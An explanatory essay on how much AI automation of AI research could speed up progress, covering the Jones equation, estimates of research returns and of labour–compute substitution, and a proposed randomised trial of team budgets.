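# Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research: why experiments are needed and how to design them

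## What the experts disagree about

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems better, from choosing ideas to running experiments and training models. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. A better AI system can also help to build its successor. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much this will speed up AI progress. In a 2025 thought experiment, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill asked how much faster progress would be if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, all worked on improving AI.

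Some people expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, with no added computing hardware. Others expect bottlenecks such as experiments, data or tasks that only people can do to limit the speed-up soon. The debate centres on software because a company can use a better AI system for research almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years.

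The million AIs are more plausible than they sound. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. AI systems use roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person an eight-hour day. That works out to the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take about a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that it might need far more at first. If an AI needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

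### What goes in and what comes out

The inputs to AI R&D include research labour, experiment compute, inference compute and training data. Research labour is the thinking and engineering that people or AI agents do. Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers spend on testing ideas rather than on training the final model. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went on experimental training and 10% on final training runs. Inference compute runs the AI agents, so a company that hands its research to agents buys research labour by buying inference compute.

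The usual measure of output is algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves that compute, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues use one simple measure of A, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A rose 700-fold.

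### The Jones equation

Most attempts at an answer start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for innovation in the economy as a whole:

dA/dt = F(L, K)^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves. L is research labour, K is experiment compute, and F combines the two into a single amount of research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) captures crowding. If λ is below 1, twice the effort yields less than twice the progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) captures how ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, F^λ · A^(−β), so under constant effort each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

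If AI agents do all the research on fixed hardware, and we ignore experiment compute for now, doubling algorithmic efficiency (A) lets the same hardware run twice as many agents, or (a shakier assumption) agents that each do twice as much research. Research effort is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Much of the debate is therefore about the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

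Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. One AI writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed triple each time (r ≈ 0.63) | Papers needed double (r = 1) | Papers needed rise by half (r ≈ 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
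| 2nd | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| 4th | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. With r below 1, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and progress keeps slowing. With r at 1.7, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into eight months. Nobody believes this would literally happen, since physical limits must eventually push r below 1. The experts disagree partly about how far away those limits are.

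Progress can still be fast when r is below 1, even though each doubling of AI software takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson give an example with r = 0.7 where the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With r = 3, the same four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. So two people who disagree about whether r exceeds 1 can both expect rapid progress in the first year.

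### When labour cannot replace compute

The calculation above let research effort grow in step with the number of AI agents, which ignores K. To bring it back, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F(L, K) = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, and σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. An example shows how much hangs on σ. Give labour and compute equal weight, start with one unit of each, and multiply labour by a million while experiment compute stays where it is:

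- If σ is 0.5, research effort does not even double.
- If σ is 1, effort rises 1,000-fold. (The formula above is undefined at this value, and F becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).)
- If σ is 2, effort rises about 250,000-fold.

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, scarce compute puts a ceiling on research output however much labour is added, which is called a compute bottleneck. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but output grows less than proportionally with labour. Above 1, labour can replace compute almost without limit, for instance because researchers run a few very carefully designed experiments instead of many.

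Whitfill and Wu derive what an explosion requires in each case. If σ is above 1, the old condition still applies and r must exceed 1. If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's weight (1−γ) must exceed 1. With a weight of two thirds on compute, for example, r must exceed 3. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

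### The case for an explosion

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on historical data. As they read it, the efficiency of AI software has doubled about every six months while the number of researchers has grown more slowly, which suggests that r is above 1. Efficiency figures also leave out new abilities, which Eth and Davidson think have mattered more than savings in compute. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI automates all of AI R&D and hardware then stays the same.

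In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden consider a scenario in which 30 AI copies replace each researcher at a company, each as capable as the person and thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, including hardware gains. They attribute half of that pace to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone means six years' worth of software progress.

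For these figures, Davidson and Houlden guess that automation initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, and they put about 60% on progress accelerating further after that. The 60% chance of three years of progress in one year does not depend on r alone, because a large enough initial speed-up that then fades slowly would also produce that result. They assume that σ = 1 and that AI software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before it hits fundamental limits, a range they admit rests on a fair amount of guesswork. According to Davidson and Houlden, the sceptics Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would last beyond a single tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

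The broadest statement of the case comes from Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so this is not an independent assessment. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if r stayed at the central values estimated from past data and no other bottleneck appeared. The second condition is a big assumption, because they call the evidence on compute mixed and know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes would delay progress. The most obvious of these processes are training runs, which can take three months or more.

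Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent one. If training became 30 times more efficient, developers could make runs three times shorter and use the remaining tenfold gain to build better systems. Their conclusion seems right as long as efficiency keeps improving at such a rate, but experts disagree about whether it will.

### The case that experiments run short

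The most common objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. A million brilliant researchers sharing the same cluster would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu give a sharper version, in which what matters may be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its best model. This number is the compute for experiments divided by the compute used to train that model. As the best models grow, each such experiment takes more compute. Better algorithms do not raise the number, because they increase effective compute for experiments and for the final model in the same proportion.

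This contradicts one of Eth and Davidson's main replies, that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If researchers could train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, they argue, everyone with a laptop could run experiments at that size. Both claims are correct under their own assumptions. The disagreement is over whether researchers can still learn anything from an experiment at the size of GPT-3 once the best models are a thousand times larger. If they can, efficiency gains relieve the shortage of compute, but the shortage remains if informative experiments have to grow along with the best models.

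OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments with less than a thousandth of its compute, which Eth and Davidson take as a sign that small experiments can teach researchers a lot. But predicting how a known recipe will behave at a larger scale is easier than predicting whether a new idea will still work there. Some ideas also work only at scale. A researcher in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) says that a method of training on human feedback that helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 may do nothing for GPT-2.

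Whitfill and Wu also argue that if researchers can learn as much from experiments at a thousandth of full scale, they can run a thousand times as many, but they gain this only once. The condition for an explosion stays the same unless AI systems keep getting better at extrapolating. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1, depending on whether they count raw compute or near-frontier experiments.

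### What five researchers guessed

Five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave the interviews behind that Forethought paper in March 2024. The interviewers described the same 900-fold increase in research labour that Davidson and Houlden later used (30 copies of each employee, thinking 30 times as fast) and asked how quickly AI would advance. The answers ranged from roughly 2 to 20 times the normal pace. The most cautious researcher thought three years of progress would take two years, and ten years of progress would take four or five. The boldest thought sixty years of progress would take three. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said the backlog of experiments waiting for compute was already delaying research.

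They disagreed even more about small experiments. Asked how much it would help to run experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible, one researcher said 5% and another said tenfold. On bugs, one estimated a 5% gain if no experiment ever had one, while two others put it at between two and five times. Part of that gap comes from differing definitions, since a "bug" can mean a coding slip or a whole experiment designed around the wrong question.

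These numbers deserve little weight as forecasts. The interviewers found the five researchers through their own professional networks, and they think the answers best represent researchers who already expect fairly quick progress. The scenario also assumed that compute would keep growing at its recent rate, so the multiples of 2 to 20 do not apply if hardware is fixed. The answers are also inconsistent. Davidson and Houlden report an average of 5 times when researchers judged the total directly, but 14 times when they judged the separate sources of gain. The interviews are more useful for showing where informed people disagree, and much of that disagreement is about how far cheap experiments can replace expensive ones.

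### The case that data or people set the pace

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that research is a search for efficiency. In *State of play of AI progress*, he argues that progress in algorithms rests on data, and that working with data is messy because researchers have to explore it, build intuitions and gamble on hunches. His example is Tülu 3, a model he helped to build. A small set of synthetic instruction-following examples turned out to improve the model's mathematics and reasoning, a result nobody could have reached by steadily optimising a score. AI systems are good at optimising scores, so on this view they speed up the part of research that matters less. He also thinks that past progress tracked the growth of compute too closely to continue through software alone.

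Lambert has since partly changed his view. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he accepts that AI systems improve AI systems. He still expects the trend to look "more linear than exponential", because he predicts more loss and repetition as companies put more agents and compute on a problem. In the Jones equation, he is claiming that λ is low, or falls as the workforce grows.

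The importance of data may depend on the field. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks. This approach suits AI R&D, since an agent can change a training method and see whether the result improves. It doesn't suit biology, where feedback comes from slow and costly experiments on real organisms. One of the researchers in the Forethought interviews made the same point about robotics.

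This makes possible a "narrow" acceleration, which neither camp discusses much. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as AI systems rapidly getting better at improving algorithms while the abilities that matter to the wider economy lag behind. An explosion in A could coincide with a decade of disappointing progress in robotics.

Another objection is to the Jones equation itself. It measures researchers in units of effort, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two things that A combines: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount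 of research a unit of inference compute yields on those tasks.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of compute is spread over more and more tasks. Tadepalli ran simulations across the plausible range of each input, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. He explicitly sets aside any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so that figure is not an overall probability. The objection can also support the opposite conclusion. Chan and colleagues observe that if no crowd of mediocre researchers can match a genius, making AI systems smarter is worth more than the standard calculation allows.

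### The quantities in dispute

Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who have worked on several of these models, reviewed the possible bottlenecks in a note for the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026). They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least sure about the link from more capable AI systems to faster algorithmic progress.

That is a more hopeful state of affairs than it may sound, because the disagreement is mostly about numbers that someone could go and measure:

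- **The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.** Nearly every calculation starts from it. In Tadepalli's model, knowing this rate would settle 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, against 24% for all the other inputs together.
- **The returns to research, r.** Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1. Someone who expects the easy ideas to run out quickly thinks it is below 1, or soon will be.
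- **The elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and experiment compute.** Anyone who expects compute to block an explosion is in effect betting that σ is below 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that it equals 1.
- **How well small-scale discoveries hold at large scale.** If they hold well, cheap experiments can replace expensive ones and compute is less of a constraint.
- **How much research output rises as AI systems improve.** This covers both the uplift that AI gives to people (what they achieve with it compared with what they would achieve without it) and what agents do alone, including whether they can take over the tasks that still need human judgement.
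- **The share of progress that comes from data,** and how much of that data only people or the physical world can supply. Lambert's position requires both to be large.

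## Why past data cannot settle the question

Several researchers have tried to estimate the returns to research, r, from the growth of AI companies and academic fields. Their estimates fall on both sides of 1, and modest corrections to the data are enough to move an estimate from one side to the other. Estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, disagree even more.

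### Estimating r from company records

In the Jones equation, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is F^λ · A^(−β). Growing research effort pushes this rate up, and ideas getting harder to find drags it down. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the push and the drag must have cancelled out, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives:

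r = λ/β = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Ho and Whitfill fill in this formula with figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They use continuous growth rates, in which 0.69 a year is a doubling and 1.1 a year is a tripling:

- Algorithmic efficiency grew at about 1.1 a year. This figure comes from studies of language models in general.
- OpenAI's compute grew at about 1.3 a year, or 3.7-fold.
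- OpenAI's staff grew at about 0.85 a year, or 2.3-fold.

To combine compute and staff, they weight each by its share of research spending. The reasoning is that a company spending its money well will buy compute until the last dollar spent on it adds as much as the last dollar spent on staff. In that case, 1% more compute raises research effort by compute's share of the budget. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute's share 59%. The share rises to about 75% if one counts only research staff, includes their equity and uses a broader definition of R&D. Ho and Whitfill take the middle, 0.67, which leaves 0.33 for staff:

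- Growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15
- r ≈ 1.1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is just below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues, using the same method with slightly different inputs, set r at about 1.

However, that r applies to a period when labour and compute grew together. If compute is fixed and σ = 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), r must be multiplied by labour's weight of 0.33, which reduces it to about 0.32.

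The exact weight on compute hardly matters for r itself, which stays between 0.93 and 0.99 for any weight from 59% to 75%. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency matters much more. Ho has since revised it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for the research organisation's newsletter. His best guess is now tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Putting those values into the same formula, with everything else unchanged, gives:

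| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | With compute fixed and σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3-fold (the original figure) | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold (Ho's later best guess) | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

One researcher's uncertainty about one input therefore makes his estimate of r range from well below 1 to well above 3. If compute is fixed and σ = 1, only the very top of his range allows an explosion.

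### Estimates from counting papers

Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by the number of papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9 and are highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models (1.07 to 3.21) excludes 1, but the intervals for the other two fields (0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71) include it.

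Chan and colleagues used these figures to calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold in a year and a half. Ho and Whitfill point out that dividing the figures by three to account for fixed compute puts all the central estimates below 1. Only the top of the language-model interval would stay above 1.

These estimates also have an oddly high λ, which averages 1.40 across the three fields, while β averages 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is the opposite of crowding. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is sound even though λ and β are not. But the predicted speed also depends on their separate values. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, Chan and colleagues' calculation would give about 23 months for the tenfold increase instead of 17.

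The best data on any kind of software come from computer chess. An earlier study, summarised in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, used records from Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine. Stockfish's developers estimate how much playing strength each update adds and log every test of a proposed change. These records give a detailed history of both output and input, from which the study estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

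The same study found median values of r above 1 in four other areas, including computer vision and reinforcement learning. The only measure of output in each of these, however, was a single average growth rate, so the study puts more weight on chess. Chess is not a close match for AI R&D, but an r below 1 where the data are best is slight evidence against an explosion. The estimate is still only just over one standard error below 1.

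### Which way the errors push

Most of the known faults in the company estimate make r look too low.

One problem is that useful research happens outside the group being counted. For example, language models use residual connections, which draw heavily on work in computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the research behind these models. A count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the academics whose ideas OpenAI uses. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in academia than in companies. If so, including academia would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r. If total effort had grown at 0.9 a year instead of 1.15, r would be 1.2. They accept that academic ideas may rarely work at the scale of the largest models, in which case the correction would be smaller.

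Headcount is also a poor proxy for research labour, since it includes people in sales and support. This would not affect the estimate of r if researchers were a constant fraction of the staff, but OpenAI may well have hired other staff faster than researchers after it released ChatGPT at the start of this period. If research staff grew at 0.6 a year rather than 0.85, r would be 1.03.

The formula also assumes that efficiency grew at a steady rate. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for this weak, and suspect that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If progress was accelerating, research effort was more than offsetting the drag, and the true r is higher than the formula gives. For example, if β is 1 and the growth rate rose by 10% a year, the true r is about 0.09 higher.

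When the only data on output is an average growth rate, nobody can check whether the Jones equation fits the history, or separate crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. We don't know which way this biases the estimates, but it makes every interval wide. The average itself is also unreliable. Some estimates of it come from fitting a line to a few models that reached the same score with less and less training compute, and one such line implies a 30,000-fold gain per year. Most estimates also leave out much of the progress in post-training (the further training that follows a model's initial training on text), which again makes r look too low.

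The main error in the other direction comes from growth in training compute. Ho warns, as do Chan and colleagues, that some apparent software progress may come from larger training runs, because some methods help more at larger scale. If so, researchers get credit for gains that came from more chips, and the estimate of r is too high.

Chan and colleagues also point out that the number of AI researchers that fixed hardware can run depends on how efficiently it runs a trained model, while existing estimates of r for AI mostly measure how efficiently developers can train one. The returns to research might be quite different for the two, and nobody knows in which direction this biases the estimates.

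Several of these corrections are small, but the starting estimate is 0.96, so even a small correction can move it across the threshold. None of the corrections provides any information about σ.

### Borrowing σ from factories

Researchers at Epoch AI had no estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at other parts of the economy. They cited Oberfield and Raval, who estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. The Epoch researchers argued that if AI research is similar, a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

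Tom Davidson reconstructs this argument and then attacks it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With σ below 1 and compute fixed, the CES formula caps research effort at γ^(σ/(σ−1)) times its starting level, where γ is the weight on compute. Davidson gives labour and compute equal weight and gets a maximum speed of about six times today's. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 on compute, the maximum would be only about two and a half times today's speed. Other estimates from economics imply maximum speeds from 2 to 100 times today's.

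Davidson has many objections to using these estimates for AI. The simplest is that they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. An explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions, and no economist has tested the formula over that range.

The estimates also mostly describe the short run. A factory that suddenly gets more workers can't do much with them until it has reorganised, so labour looks like a poor substitute for machines. Over longer periods firms find new ways of working, and σ seems closer to 1. AI researchers that think very fast might reorganise in days or weeks.

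Another difference is that factory data cover changes in the number of workers, whereas an explosion would also make the workers smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the company's best rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that worker quality matters in a way the factory estimates leave out.

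Finally, Davidson thinks the implied ceilings are too low. With unlimited brilliant researchers, a company could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every piece of code, while a washing-machine factory has no comparable options. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and doubts even a maximum of 30, so he thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that algorithmic efficiency could improve 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

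The objections about range and time scale seem to rule out relying on the figure of 0.7, but they don't provide a replacement. Davidson's range for σ comes mainly from his intuition about the maximum speed, which is close to what is in dispute. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

The sceptic can also reply that the scarce input is experiments at close to the scale of the best models. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress would then have slowed down already, which it has not. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer such experiments than ten years ago.

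A fall in the worldwide number of large experiments is some evidence that progress doesn't depend on them, but it isn't conclusive. The total can fall while each leading company runs as many large experiments as before, by spending a constant fraction of its growing compute on them. And if part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, the last ten years don't show that researchers could have made the same progress without those runs.

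### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ from AI companies themselves. They put together data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method uses the fact that computing power has become much cheaper relative to wages. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of labour (L) and research compute (K) for a given amount of research, its choices should follow

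ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company with σ = 2 will use four times as much compute per employee, and one with σ = 1 will use twice as much. A company with σ = 0 will change nothing, because each researcher needs a fixed amount.

On this basis, Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, and an explosion would not run into a compute bottleneck.

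They then replace raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run (research compute divided by training compute). This gives an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour without adding experiments achieves nothing.

The same purchases can imply a high or a low σ, as an invented example shows. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per employee. Its use of compute has grown by a larger factor than the price fell, so σ = 2. But suppose the best models now also take 1,000 times as much compute to train. A near-frontier experiment has then become 100 times more expensive relative to wages, and the company runs a tenth as many per employee. The number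 of experiments has fallen by a smaller factor than their price rose, so σ = 0.5. Either way, the company's spending on compute has risen 10-fold relative to its wage bill. That rise could mean that compute replaced labour or that researchers could not do without expensive experiments, depending on whether the input that matters is compute itself or near-frontier experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

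| Version | σ using raw compute | σ using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. This is true of the right-hand column, but the left-hand column is less stable. Calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from above 1 to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to distinguish from it.

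The estimate in the right-hand column has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run constant in their data. They admit that this could make the estimate badly wrong. In effect, the estimate depends on how headcounts changed with prices after accounting for training compute.

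Adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. That is one reason to lean towards the second version, but Whitfill and Wu still draw no firm conclusion, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. More data of the same kind would make both estimates more precise without showing which to believe.

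### No example of abundant labour on fixed compute

A deeper problem is that labour and compute have grown together, which better records would not change. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ. If they had grown at exactly the same rate, even perfect data on research effort would not show how well one replaces the other.

They have not grown at exactly the same rate, but the difference is too small to help much. Take OpenAI's growth rates from earlier in this section and run them for three years, so that compute grows about 49-fold and staff about 13-fold. With a starting weight of 0.67 on compute, the formula gives very similar histories for very different values of σ, and then very different futures:

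| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research effort over the three years | 25-fold | 35-fold |
| Growth if labour rises a million-fold and compute is fixed | 1.5-fold | about 110,000-fold |

No one observes research effort directly, and the measurements are too uncertain to distinguish a 25-fold rise from a 35-fold one. But the predicted effect of a million-fold increase in labour differs by a factor of more than 70,000 between the two values of σ.

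Compute also grew slightly faster than staff, so the past data show what happens when each researcher gets more compute. In an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, each researcher, human or AI, would instead have far less.

The speed of the change is new as well. Jones wrote his equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. The equation predicts enormous progress almost immediately if the workforce is enormous. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version of the equation that limits how much research can happen in parallel, but it is harder to estimate from the available data.

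Past data also provide little evidence about researchers who are much smarter than today's. If making researchers smarter helps more than adding researchers, r is higher than estimated. But Ho and Whitfill add that r could be lower if the output that matters is also intelligence, which has plausibly grown much more slowly than algorithmic efficiency.

### The case for experiments, and an objection

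Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data through theory and statistics, and that experiments, which can create situations that history lacks, are now the best way to learn more. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each one discovers. Because the budgets are random, differences in results can't be due to better teams getting more compute or to everything in the industry growing at once. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from better data.

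This seems right for σ in particular. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Such figures would improve the estimates of r, but they would still describe companies that increased labour and compute together. Whitfill and Wu, who have worked hardest on the historical data, plan to run randomised trials.

Experiments have limits too, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that they will fully settle the matter. Researchers still have to choose a model to interpret the results, and they could choose the wrong one. Testing whether an idea works at the scale of the best AI models takes enough compute to train one, which very few organisations have. An affordable experiment might give a team ten times the usual labour per unit of compute, but nowhere near a million times.

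A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay liked the idea of doing science but doubted that these were the right experiments. The commenter found it hard to imagine useful data that machine-learning research was not already producing, and asked why researchers don't instead study the real tasks that AI would have to take over and what stops AI systems from doing them. Possible barriers include needing too many examples, failing to generalise, having no recordings of people doing the work to learn from, and being unable to keep learning on the job. The commenter thought that measuring how fast AI systems are overcoming these barriers would address the central question more directly.

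The objection is partly right. Every calculation in this section that uses r to predict an explosion assumes that AI can do all the research. If AI remains unable to do some essential task, research will be limited by how fast people can do it, and r will overstate what AI can achieve. Studying the barriers would help to show whether and when full automation might arrive.

It would not show how much faster progress would then become. An AI system could overcome every barrier on the commenter's list and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish. Someone who doubts that AI will automate research soon has good reason to study the tasks first, but anyone who already expects it needs to know σ. To measure σ, a researcher has to vary labour and compute separately.

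## Giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute

The most direct way to vary labour and compute separately is to hand them out by lottery. An experimenter recruits a number of similar research teams and sets them all the same goal, such as cutting the compute it takes to train a language model to a given standard. Chance then decides which of four budgets each team gets:

- **Baseline:** the usual staff and the usual experiment compute.
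- **More labour:** twice the staff, with the usual compute.
- **More compute:** the usual staff, with twice the compute.
- **Both:** twice the staff and twice the compute.

Cunningham and colleagues put a trial of this kind on their wish list for AI companies, while warning that it would be expensive.

Unless labour and compute are assigned at random, it is hard to tell how much they affect the results. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, runs that used more of their computing budget scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. This doesn't show that extra compute raised the scores, since an agent whose search is going well may carry on for longer and so use more compute.

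A lottery also removes the need to assume, as the estimates from company records do, that each company chose the cheapest mix of people and compute. Whitfill accepts that this assumption may be wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring so fast between 2021 and 2024 that the cost of absorbing new staff could have distorted their choices.

### What each arm measures

Teams with bigger budgets make more progress, and the more progress they make, the harder the next improvement becomes. To keep this effect (β in the Jones equation) out of the comparison, the experimenter can measure how long each team takes to get from the same starting efficiency to the same target. According to the equation, this time is inversely proportional to F^λ, whatever β is.

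*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a similar method in a benchmark where a human or an AI designs experiments and a separate coding agent runs them. It takes the final score of the weaker of two runs and compares how much compute each run needed to reach that score. Below, a team's speed is the inverse of the time it needs, with the baseline set to 1.

The labour arm measures how much a team gains from extra staff when compute is fixed, and the compute arm measures how much it gains from extra compute when staff are fixed. If the gain from compute is larger, compute has the larger weight. These two arms cannot separate σ from λ, however, because a small gain from extra staff could mean either that the team ran short of compute (low σ) or that its members duplicated each other's work (low λ).

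The fourth arm separates them. When labour and compute both double, research effort F doubles for any value of σ, so speed rises by a factor of 2^λ. Here are three cases with equal weights on labour and compute:

| | Twice the labour | Twice the compute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, λ = 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| σ = 1, λ = 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| σ = 2, λ = 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.70 |

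Only the last column distinguishes these cases. But if labour then grew a million-fold while compute stayed fixed, speed would rise 2-fold in the first case, about 300-fold in the second and about 13,000-fold in the third.

A quick way to read such results is to compare the gain from both inputs together with the product of the two single gains (1.33 × 1.33 = 1.78). If the gain from both is larger than the product, σ is below 1, and if it is smaller, σ is above 1. Under the CES formula, this works for any weights and any λ. Adding the single gains would mislead, because the gain in the "both" arm exceeds their sum in all three rows.

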